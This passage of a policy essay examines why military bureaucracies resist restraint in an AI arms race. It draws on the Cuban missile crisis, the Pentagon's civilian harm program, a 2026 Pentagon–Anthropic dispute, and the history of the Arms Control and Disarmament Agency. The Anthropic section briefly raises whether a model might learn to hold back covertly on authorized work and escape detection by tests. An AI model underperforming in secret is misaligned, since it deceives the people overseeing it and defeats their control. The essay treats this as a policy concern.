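In the organizational model, a government mostly does what its organizations already have routines for. Soviet crews sent to install missiles secretly in Cuba laid out the launch sites much as they did at home, with little camouflage, and American analysts recognized the pattern in photographs from spy planes. In the bargaining model, policy results from arguments among officials with different jobs and unequal influence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to attack Cuba, other advisers wanted to negotiate, and Kennedy settled on a naval blockade.

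A mandate for restraint could fail in two ways. A president might order the Pentagon to avoid an AI race, and its staff might continue their familiar routines for buying and fielding weapons without anyone objecting to the order. Or the officials in charge of restraint might argue forcefully for it and lose because they had less money and fewer allies in Congress than their opponents. Stephen Krasner, an early critic of Graham Allison's work on bureaucratic politics, replied in 1972 that presidents choose most of the people in these arguments and can overrule them. On that view, blaming the bureaucracy understates presidents' responsibility.

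Morton Halperin worked in the Pentagon under President Johnson and on the National Security Council staff under Nixon. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he introduced the idea of organizational essence, the dominant group's view of what an organization's work and abilities should be. He argued that officials fight hard for whatever they think belongs to the essence, neglect other tasks, and try to get rid of any that take money or good people away from it.

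Pilots have long dominated the US Air Force, and they see flying combat aircraft as its essence. Air Force leaders were slow to embrace long-range missiles in the early 1950s. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft, including drones, to Iraq and Afghanistan had been like pulling teeth.

Gates's complaint also shows that an organization's essence doesn't always push it toward a race. Pilots who are attached to flying may hold back the drones that are central to an AI race. That would do little to reassure China, though, because pilots who resist drones usually want more crewed fighters instead.

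### Money, careers and blame

A defense organization's budget tends to grow with the threat it describes. In 1960 American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. Air Force intelligence, whose service stood to build most of the American missiles in response, gave the highest forecasts. Army and Navy intelligence, whose services competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the main American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers.

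The services could produce this pattern without lying, because the evidence was thin and each service read it in the way that suited its plans. The low forecasts also suggest that rival offices could help correct inflated threats, since offices competing for the same money have a reason to question them. A race-avoidance office, however, would weaken its own case for funding if it succeeded, because the danger would look smaller.

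Promotion rules also shape which jobs officers seek. Before 1986, ambitious American officers avoided the Joint Staff and other posts shared by the services because each service ran its own promotions and rewarded time spent commanding its own ships, squadrons and battalions. That year, Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which generally required joint duty for promotion to general or admiral, and able officers began to seek those posts. No comparable law rewards an officer for spending three years negotiating over autonomous weapons.

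Intelligence analysts risk more blame for missing a real threat than for warning of a false one. A missed threat may end up in the newspapers, while an analyst who raised a false alarm can usually say that the enemy changed course. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had believed. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that this failure had helped push analysts toward the worst case in 2002, when they wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

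Unequal blame can lead an analyst to warn of a threat that probably doesn't exist. Suppose that missing a Chinese project to race ahead would hurt an analyst ten times as much as reporting one that didn't exist. If the chance of such a project is *q*, the analyst does better to report it when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11, about 9 percent. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of two-thirds, a president should hold back as long as the chance that China is racing is below 33 percent. Between 9 and 33 percent, the analyst reports a race, and if the report leaves out the odds, the president decides to race even though China probably isn't racing.

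The bias can also reverse. The agencies had suffered for overestimating the threat from Iraq. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, an awkward finding for a president pressing for sanctions.

### Secrecy, suppliers and measures of success

Secrecy hides restraint as well as it hides dangerous weapons. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. It could not prove this to inspectors later, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly to remove weapons that no longer existed. If the Pentagon canceled an autonomous weapon because it was too likely to start a fight by accident, classification might keep Beijing from ever finding out.

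Secrecy also keeps an organization's mistakes from its own leaders. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan searched military records for accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. In one case, on October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile in a previously scheduled test, although other missiles at the base had just received nuclear warheads. Sagan found that officers often kept such events quiet or blamed individuals, so the organization learned little from them. The Senate committee's proposed record of AI near misses would face the same problem.

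Governments can make exceptions to secrecy. In 2010 the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, after keeping it secret for decades. It could do that because the total doesn't help an enemy destroy or copy a warhead. But a detailed account of why an AI system failed might help an enemy a great deal.

Suppliers and legislators can keep a program going after the military has lost interest. In 2012 the Army wanted to pause work at its tank plant in Lima, Ohio, because it had enough modern tanks. Members of Congress from both parties worried about losing jobs and skills, so they added money to keep the plant running. They don't always win, but ending one program, the F-22 fighter, took a popular president and a determined defense secretary. In 2009 President Obama and Secretary Robert Gates wanted to stop buying the plane, which had suppliers in more than 40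 states. Obama threatened a veto, and the Senate voted 58 to 40 to end production.

An organization's measures of success affect how it responds to a mandate for restraint, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has measured how fast it deploys AI. The classic warning about relying on a poor measure comes from the Vietnam War, when American commanders judged progress largely by the number of enemy dead. In an operation that began in late 1968, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,889 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that thousands of the dead had been civilians.

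Armed forces can learn to value prevention. Naval aviators once accepted crashes as a normal part of flying, and in 1954 alone the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. The Navy then redesigned its carrier decks, standardized its procedures and tracked its accident rate, which fell by more than 90 percent over the following decades. It had a strong motive because its own pilots were dying in the crashes. A squadron commander would find it harder to picture the people who would benefit from avoiding an AI race.

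### Whether armed forces prefer to attack

In 1984 three political scientists published related arguments that militaries inherently prefer offensive doctrines, meaning plans to win by attacking first or carrying the war to the enemy. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* gives the fullest account of why. An attacker can follow a rehearsed plan, while a defender has to improvise. Offensives need larger forces, which justify larger budgets. They are also complicated, so civilians find it harder to second-guess the officers who plan them.

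Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* examines the French, German and Russian war plans of 1914. All three general staffs planned to attack, although machine guns and barbed wire gave the defender a great advantage. Stephen Van Evera called this the "cult of the offensive" and argued that it helped cause the First World War. Leaders who thought attacking was easy also thought waiting was dangerous, so they mobilized in haste.

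A force designed to win by letting AI decide faster has much the same attractions. It fights to its own plan, it is expensive, and outsiders struggle to judge it. It also carries the danger Van Evera described, because each side expects to lose if it hesitates.

Posen thought that civilians sometimes overrule officers. In the 1930s the leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force wanted bombers, which they expected to win wars. From late 1937, as the threat from Germany grew, Thomas Inskip, the civilian minister who coordinated defense, made them prioritize the fighters that defended Britain in 1940. The case suggests that civilians can impose a less offensive doctrine on a service that dislikes it, and Posen expects them to do so when they are frightened enough. Fear of China seems to have had the opposite effect in Washington, where the civilians are the ones demanding speed.

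Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) disputes the premise that officers naturally prefer to attack, citing the French army's adoption of a defensive doctrine between the world wars. In Kier's account, French politicians on the left feared that a long-serving professional army might turn against the republic, and in 1928 they cut conscription to one year. French officers were convinced that one-year soldiers could only defend. Officers in other armies thought such soldiers could attack, so the belief came from French military culture rather than from the law. If Kier is right, whether armed forces race depends on what civilians ask of them and what their officers have learned to believe, rather than on anything common to all armed forces.

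In a 1986 article on the origins of the First World War, Sagan raised another difficulty for the theory. Some of the offensive plans of 1914 made sense because of alliances. Russia had to attack Germany early because otherwise Germany could have defeated France first and then turned east. An offensive plan is therefore weak evidence of military self-interest unless one can show that a disinterested government would have chosen differently. Similarly, Hegseth's AI strategy might reflect bureaucratic interest or an honest judgment about China.

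Officers have also favored limits on weapons they thought useless or dangerous to their own side. At Loos in 1915, British gas drifted back over British trenches. In the Second World War, neither Britain nor Germany used gas against the other's troops, although Germany had nerve agents its enemies lacked. Fear of retaliation was part of the reason. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) adds that gas didn't suit the way either army wanted to fight. Many officers had a similar view of biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969.

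The service chiefs at first refused to give up nuclear artillery shells. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoir that his staff had recommended eliminating the shells because they were troublesome, expensive to modernize and unnecessary now that conventional weapons were so accurate. The chiefs accepted the proposal in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush wanted a much larger cut and the Soviet Union was falling apart.

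Unreliable AI might well join this list. Officers would have good reason to keep a targeting system off the battlefield if it confused friendly trucks with enemy ones, because it would endanger their own forces. That reason would not apply to a system that worked perfectly, even if it frightened China.

### The civilian harm program

The Pentagon's recent Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program was something close to an experiment in giving combat commands a mission of restraint. It placed specialists in the commands to help them avoid killing civilians and learn from the cases where they did. Hunke, of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, traces the underlying policy to Trump's first term, when Congress required the Pentagon to write one. In August 2022, the Biden administration expanded the idea into a plan with 133 actions to complete by September 2025. Congress also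 passed a law requiring a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

The specialists mapped where civilians lived and what they depended on. Some served as a "red team" to challenge proposed strikes. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for the program, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, written by a staff member of the same advocacy group. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) puts the peak at just under 200 people and the yearly cost at about $80 million, which is less than the price of one F-35 fighter. The center received $7 million of that.

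The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the plan's steering committee of senior officials did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The plan called for career tracks that would have made hiring easier, but the department was not going to finish them in time. Allison's organizational model would predict these failures, and they happened under leaders who supported the program. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives.

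According to the Daily Herald, officials received an order on the new administration's first day to plan the center's "disestablishment". Hegseth asked the commanders of the major commands to choose among cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office near Washington, and ending the program. ProPublica reports that nine commands chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and that the other two refused all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Hegseth's staff that the program "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". ProPublica reporter Megan Rose said in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel, 2026) that the commanders also cited a moral interest in protecting civilians.

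Hegseth went much further than the option most of them had chosen. During 2025, the civilian protection center shrank from 40 people to nine and Central Command's team shrank to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). By the time the United States attacked Iran in 2026, about two dozen civilian protection staff remained, some of them part-time.

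Staff scaled back the program without any published decision to end it. The inspector general found that in February 2025 the Army's secretary and the acting head of Pentagon policy each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or greatly reduce the center, and that he had still not announced an answer by April 2026. Meanwhile, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that had been on schedule for completion in October 2025. One command had largely given up its specialists by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

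The Army's position fits Halperin's theory. It hosted the center for the whole department, and its leaders called the program redundant and wanted Congress to repeal the law behind it. However, a civilian appointee heads the Army, so its position may reflect the administration's views more than those of soldiers. Krasner and Kier explain the rest of the case better than Posen does, because the officers who would use force defended the program and the politicians in charge overruled them.

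The law did some good, because Congress has not repealed the requirement for a center and nine people still work there. Similarly, when Hegseth announced the end of the Women, Peace and Security program in April 2025, he said the department would still do the minimum the statute required, Lawfare reported. But the minimum can be very small. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department was obeying the law on the center because it still had full-time staff there. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the center to do specific work, and that the center lacked the tools for some of that work.

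Money from Congress did not settle the matter either. The Pentagon once estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million a year. Just Security reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026 after the Pentagon cut its own request. It also reports that outsiders cannot tell how the department has spent that money, and that the 2027 request appears to include nothing for the plan.

An American strike on the first day of the Iran war may have partly revived the program. It hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of the investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence. The program's specialists were there to catch that sort of error, though nobody has shown that they would have caught this one. In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff, and the commanders again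 supported the program. One defense official told ProPublica that the program would be "dead" without them.

The commanders' support is encouraging for anyone who wants the Pentagon to adopt restraint, but most of their arguments were about fighting well. Striking misidentified targets wastes munitions, angers allies and helps the enemy recruit. The remaining staff have found another argument that fits current priorities, which is saving time. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent, and several more units have asked for it. A race-avoidance office could argue on similar practical grounds for testing AI weapons before use, but not for keeping a reliable weapon in storage.

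### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Restraint can also come from a supplier. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

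On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address foreign sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

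The Pentagon mainly argues that voters elect a president to command the armed forces and Congress sets the legal limits, so a company's executives have no standing to add their own. It also argues that a commander can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object partway through. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government told judges that the company might "pull the plug", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it.

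Anthropic's argument is mostly about what its product can do. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, and it could not see how the military used Claude, enforce those terms by technical means, or change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

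On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She agreed that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On March 4, just after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Officials had also kept discussing how to use Mythos, then the company's newest model.

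A month later, on September 25, the Pentagon won in a different court under a different statute, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

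The two judges had partly different worries. Anthropic can't alter a model that is already in use, but it trains the next one. Whether Katsas's fear is reasonable depends on whether the Pentagon's own tests would detect a model that had learned to hold back. If they wouldn't, the department has the same problem with every supplier, including those that accept its terms.

Anthropic's limits concerned how one country uses AI, so the dispute was not directly about a race with China, but it shows how the Pentagon reacts when somebody else sets the limit. On February 24, Hegseth objected to the company's veto and did not argue that lethal autonomous warfare with Claude was a good idea. Organization theorists would expect that objection from almost any secretary, because organizations guard their autonomy. A similar rule from Congress would not raise the same objection, although he might dislike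 it for other reasons. The dispute also shows how little one supplier can achieve alone. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and other companies have now seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses.

### What money and rules can change

Several of these obstacles come from how the organizations are managed, and Congress or a willing secretary could reduce them. Promotion is probably the easiest to change, since Goldwater-Nichols provides a tested method. Intelligence chiefs could require analysts to state the odds of a Chinese breakthrough and could score their forecasts for false alarms as well as misses. One more memorandum could require Hegseth's monthly reports to include failed tests and near misses alongside deployment speed. Funding is harder to change. The civilian harm program had appropriations and a statute, but neither was enough to protect it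 from a secretary who wanted to end it. Legislators will keep protecting factories in their districts, though they could protect factories that make inspection equipment just as readily.

Other obstacles come from what an armed force is for. It has to be ready in case restraint fails, so its planners prepare for what an enemy could do, not only for what it will probably do. It also has to hide its weaknesses. Its commanders are responsible for the lives of particular soldiers, and a good commander would be reluctant to accept a slower weapon that may get some of them killed, even if it reduces the chance of a war that might never have happened.

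Commanders can still give honest evidence about whether a weapon works and how it might fail, and the record suggests that many will defend restraint that helps them fight. But the decision to forgo a working weapon because of how a rival would respond has to come from someone whose career and conscience don't depend on winning the next battle.

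## A separate agency for restraint: the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency came closer than any other American institution to having race-avoidance as its mission. Congress created it in 1961, and it lasted 38 years. Its staff of about 200 studied, proposed and negotiated limits on weapons, and the agency commanded no forces and built no weapons itself. Its director could take a dispute with the Pentagon or the State Department to the president.

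### What the agency could and could not do

President Eisenhower had put Harold Stassen in charge of disarmament, but Stassen worked in the White House and clashed with the secretary of state. President Kennedy's adviser John McCloy wanted a separate agency because he feared that disarmament would otherwise be "buried in the State Department". Thomas Graham, a former general counsel of the agency, explained to senators in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008) that the State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries. Pressing Pakistan about its nuclear program makes that harder, and inside the department the people responsible for relations with Pakistan usually win the argument. Holum, the agency's last director, describes it in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* as a counterweight to the Pentagon, which tends to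 oppose any limit on American military options.

Kennedy chose a Republican, former deputy defense secretary William Foster, as the first director to show that the agency belonged to the political mainstream. But former defense secretary Robert Lovett warned Congress that the agency might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks", according to *ACDA*, a short history by Krepon, a former staff member.

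The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (U.S. Congress, 1961) made the agency's director the principal adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state. It let the agency pay for research on many subjects, including how to reduce the danger of war through "accident, miscalculation, or possible surprise attack". The agency could also prepare and conduct negotiations. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons, could share secret weapons data with the agency's cleared staff.

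The act limited the director's powers. The director negotiated under the secretary of state's direction, and only a treaty or a new law could commit the United States to disarm. The director could advise against a missile but could not delay it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency's clearest success was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the mid-1960s the State Department was promoting a nuclear force that NATO allies would own and operate together, but the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed West Germany a share in it. Graham says the agency argued for the treaty almost alone within the executive branch, against strong opposition from the State Department, and then led the American side in the negotiations.

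Graham is loyal to the agency, and it had more help than this account suggests. Ireland had been campaigning for a similar agreement at the United Nations since 1958. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, alarmed both Washington and Moscow. A committee of prominent outsiders urged President Johnson to seek a treaty in January 1965, and the Senate endorsed the effort in May 1966 by 84 votes to 0. Johnson settled the matter by giving up the kind of shared ownership that Moscow opposed. But the agency kept pursuing the proposal while the State Department resisted it, and the agency's lawyers had a text ready when Johnson decided. An office inside the State Department would probably have had to drop the proposal.

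The treaty mainly restrained other countries, however, and the agency had a harder time restraining the United States. Krepon recalls that around 1970 it warned against leaving missiles with multiple warheads uncontrolled, which annoyed President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. The United States deployed the missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. The agency had predicted the Soviet response correctly but had not persuaded Nixon. An AI agency would also have to predict how a rival would respond to a weapon that works and persuade the president to hold back.

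### How it lost influence

At first the agency chaired the committees where departments worked out arms control policy. It began losing those posts in 1969, according to *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources* (1984), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By 1983 the agency belonged to more than 20 such groups and chaired none. Director Gerard Smith led the official delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, while Kissinger dealt with Moscow through a private channel unknown to Smith.

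The talks produced two agreements in 1972, which Senator Henry Jackson attacked. Graham says the White House then cut the agency's budget by 30 percent in 1973. GAO's figures suggest a smaller cut, from an average of about $9.1 million a year to about $8 million in fiscal 1974. Permanent staff fell from 189 in 1969 to 156 in 1974. Spending on outside research fell most, from about $6 million in fiscal 1966 to about $1 million in fiscal 1975. The agency's own managers later made this worse by holding back research money until late in the year in case they needed it elsewhere.

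Much at the agency depended on its director. Fred Iklé, whom Nixon appointed after the 1972 election, was skeptical of arms control, yet Graham credits him with restoring the agency. President Carter's first director, Paul Warnke, believed in its mission but attracted so much hostility that he left in 1978 to avoid endangering the next SALT treaty. Early in the Reagan administration, Krepon writes, the agency usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements. By fiscal 1983 it had 154 staff, the fewest since its first year, and for much of that year about 30 percent of its top posts were vacant or held by acting officials.

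Meanwhile, other departments hired their own arms control experts. In *The State Department and Arms Control*, a 1989 paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lind counted at least four State Department offices working directly on arms control. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) found that most arms control ambassadors by then worked for the State Department and that experienced staff were leaving the agency for other parts of the government. Arms control had become important enough that the larger departments wanted to run it themselves.

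### Arms control impact statements

In 1975 Congress tried to give the agency more influence over weapons before the government decided whether to fund them. A new law required the executive branch to send an arms control impact statement with its budget request for any nuclear weapons program, and for any other military program that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. The National Security Council could add cheaper programs on the agency director's advice. Each statement had to analyze how the program would affect arms control policy and negotiations. Reviewers were supposed to consider, for example, whether a weapon would make a crisis more stable, whether limits on it would be easy to verify, and whether it would encourage an arms race.

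Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, reviewed the system's first two years in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977). He found that the Pentagon and the agency that built nuclear weapons at first drafted the statements on their own programs. The arms control agency only commented, because its leaders relied on the Pentagon for information and did not want to criticize it publicly. In August 1976, after authorizing that year's defense budget, Congress received 16 statements, although at least 70 programs seemed to need one. Most of the statements were a single paragraph long and largely favorable.

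By November of the next year, the Pentagon had drafted no statements, so a National Security Council staff member wrote them by editing the arms control agency's internal analyses. Congress received 26 statements and a list of 76 programs that the administration said would have no impact. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of those 76 programs needed statements too.

A Pentagon official complained to GAO that Congress had asked the department to "shoot ourselves in the foot". That is a good argument for having someone else write the statements, though it might not have been enough. Staats compared ten of the arms control agency's internal analyses with the edited versions and found that the originals contained more information but not much more analysis. The process also made it harder for the agency to get information. Pentagon officials who had answered questions by telephone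 began to insist on meetings, and some let the agency's analysts read documents but not take notes.

The Pentagon argued that the law covered only weapons technology, while the arms control agency wanted to include civilian technology with military uses, a distinction that would matter a great deal for AI. In 1978 Congress largely took the agency's side by changing the wording to "technology with potential military application", according to the U.S. Code. But a broad rule produces a lot of paperwork. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found that 300 lines in the defense and energy budgets met the criteria.

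Staats saw only the first two years of the system, and the White House promised to let the arms control agency do most of the drafting from the third year. But the law also barred courts from enforcing the requirement. Environmental impact statements have had more effect partly because opponents of a project can sue when an agency's statement is inadequate. Congress repealed the arms control requirement in 1994.

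### The price of the chemical weapons treaty

The agency led the development of American options for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. The Stimson Center doubted there would have been a treaty to sign without the agency. The agency then lost its independence as a result of the Senate's approval of the treaty.

After the 1994 elections, Senator Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and tried to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. President Clinton resisted at first. But his administration wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention by early 1997, so that the United States could help design its inspections. Helms could keep the convention from reaching a vote. In December 1996 the White House told John Holum, the agency's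 director, that the agency could not stay independent. All four of his assistant directors had left by early 1997, and he had no hope of getting successors past Helms.

Clinton agreed in April 1997 to merge the agency into the State Department, and the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention the same month by 74 votes to 26. The agency had 250 employees when it closed on April 1, 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night*. Dean Rust, who had worked there for more than 25 years, said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that nobody lost a job, but the staff had T-shirts made showing an ocean liner sinking into the State Department.

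It may have been a good trade. The convention now has 193 members, and Krepon, who admired the agency's work, calls the convention a bulwark against chemical weapons. But if a president is willing to give up an agency for one treaty, the agency is in a weak position to argue with that president about the next weapon.

### Whether it should have closed

Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, another Heritage Foundation paper, argued that too little negotiating remained to justify a separate agency with a budget of $61.2 million, because the Cold War was over and the existing treaties would take decades to carry out. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments could do the remaining work. Tierney, who had worked at the agency for 12 years, also thought it was wrong to pay an agency to promote arms control as the preferred way to protect a country, when it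 is only one way of doing so.

Tierney's best evidence is that the United States reached some of its most important arms agreements while the agency was weak. In 1987, for example, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, negotiated a ban on a whole class of missiles. This suggests that a determined president can do without a strong arms control agency.

Defenders of the agency worried more about presidents who had not made up their minds or had heard only one side. Rust said that if the secretary of state now sided with a regional bureau against the arms control experts, the issue was "dead", whereas the agency had been able to take it to the president. He admitted that directors rarely used this right against the secretary. Still, Graham recalls that in 1993 the agency was for a long time alone in wanting to extend the moratorium on nuclear tests, and Clinton extended it.

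Graham also argued that a neglected agency could recover because its structure stayed in place, while an office inside a department might disappear for good. The agency's record supports this, as its staff rose from 156 in 1974 to 199 by 1979, and Congress increased its budget again after the cuts of the early 1980s.

The Pentagon's position in 1993 is more puzzling. When the Clinton administration first considered a merger, the secretary of defense's office wanted to keep the agency independent and strengthen it, and only the State Department disagreed. Defense officials may have valued the agency's expertise. They may also have preferred a small agency to a more powerful State Department, or found that the agency rarely got in their way.

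### The staff after the merger

Holum tried to preserve an independent voice inside the State Department. Under the merger agreement, a new under secretary would attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and could send the president a dissenting memorandum, which the secretary of state had to forward. Holum asked Secretary Madeleine Albright to accept this last point in the car on the way to a White House meeting. They took opposite sides at the meeting, and she agreed on the way back.

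The arrangement lasted less than two years. President George W. Bush gave the post to John Bolton, who openly disliked formal arms control. In 2005 Secretary Condoleezza Rice announced that the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus would merge. By 2013 Holum had concluded that the reorganization had failed. In his view, the top arms control official could no longer contradict the secretary, and the technical experts were leaving because career diplomats took the senior jobs. *Organizing for Arms Control* (Ratz, 2013), a Harvard study based partly on interviews, also found that the government's analysis and decisions had suffered, and recommended reviving an independent agency.

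Holum's best example of the difference a separate agency might make is a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which had nuclear weapons and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The department's nonproliferation experts objected to the agreement from 2005 to 2007, but lost to colleagues who wanted closer relations with India. Holum thinks an advocate outside the department almost certainly would not have stopped the agreement, but might have obtained better terms.

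The State Department later separated the two bureaus, then merged them again in July 2025. There had been four earlier reshuffles since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reported that the department also laid off staff that month, including diplomats who worked with other countries on cyber and digital policy. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised concerns about job losses across the department but did not object to the new structure for arms control.

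The under secretary's job has since grown well beyond arms control. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that he also oversees counterterrorism and international drug enforcement. He praised the merged bureau because the two old ones had often been "at odds with each other". The founders of the arms control agency had wanted officials to argue out such disagreements in front of the president. Most of the achievements he listed for the bureau involved keeping technology from adversaries or selling American nuclear energy abroad. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired the month before he testified.

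### How the agency scores

Of the five tests of real adoption, the agency did best on its legal mandate. Its statute survived seven changes of president, even when the new president wanted little from the agency, and closing the agency took another act of Congress. It also had its own budget, although the White House could shrink it.

The agency was a good place to build a career in arms control while it lasted. *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* (Goodby and Koplow, 2021) describes a staff who identified strongly with the mission, and scientists borrowed from universities for two years at a time. Holum found that career diplomats, by contrast, often stopped advancing if they spent years mastering arms control.

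The agency's greatest weakness was its lack of influence. The director could appeal to the president but could not delay a program, and the impact statements came too late or contained too little information. In 1983 Congress required the director to attend National Security Council meetings on weapons purchases and the defense budget, but it could not require the president to listen. Agency officials told GAO that their influence depended largely on the director's relations with the president and the secretary of state.

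The agency never had a good measure of success. People usually judge it by its treaties, which are a poor measure of whether an arms race is under way. Between 1961 and 1986, the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 2,500 warheads to about 40,000. The agency probably made the race less dangerous by helping to limit nuclear tests, missile defenses and the number of nuclear states, but did not prevent it.

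### What an AI agency would lack

In 1961 the government held most of the knowledge that the arms control agency needed, so Congress could give the agency access through a clause about secret weapons data. Private companies now hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI, and government review of their new models is still voluntary. An AI agency that relied on the companies' goodwill would have reason to avoid criticizing them, just as the arms control agency had reason to avoid criticizing the Pentagon. Congress could instead give the AI agency a legal right to examine models before release.

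Hiring would also be difficult, because leading AI companies pay much more than the government. Borrowing staff for short periods worked well with universities, but an AI company would not want a competitor's employee to inspect its unreleased model and then return to their old job.

A small agency might also struggle to build the tools for checking an agreement. GAO describes a remote monitoring system for nuclear materials that the arms control agency designed. The system had cost more than $4 million by the end of 1982 and was as much as two or three years behind schedule. The agency's own staff lacked the skills to develop it.

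Impact statements accompanied an annual budget, but the Pentagon now wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release, so statements for AI would need a different timetable. Cost would be a poor guide to which AI programs need one, since a cheap software update could let a drone operate without human approval. An arms control official made the same point to Staats in the 1970s, saying that a weapon's cost has little to do with the damage it does to arms control. A better rule would require a statement whenever the Pentagon gives a system a new power, such as choosing its own targets, and have the agency write it before the system enters service.

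The lack of technical expertise would matter less for this work. To judge how China might respond to a swarm of drones near Taiwan, the agency would need people who understand the Chinese military and the history of crises. It could learn what the drones do from Pentagon test results, if the law gave it access. But it would have little influence over competition between the companies.

### Proposals for a new agency

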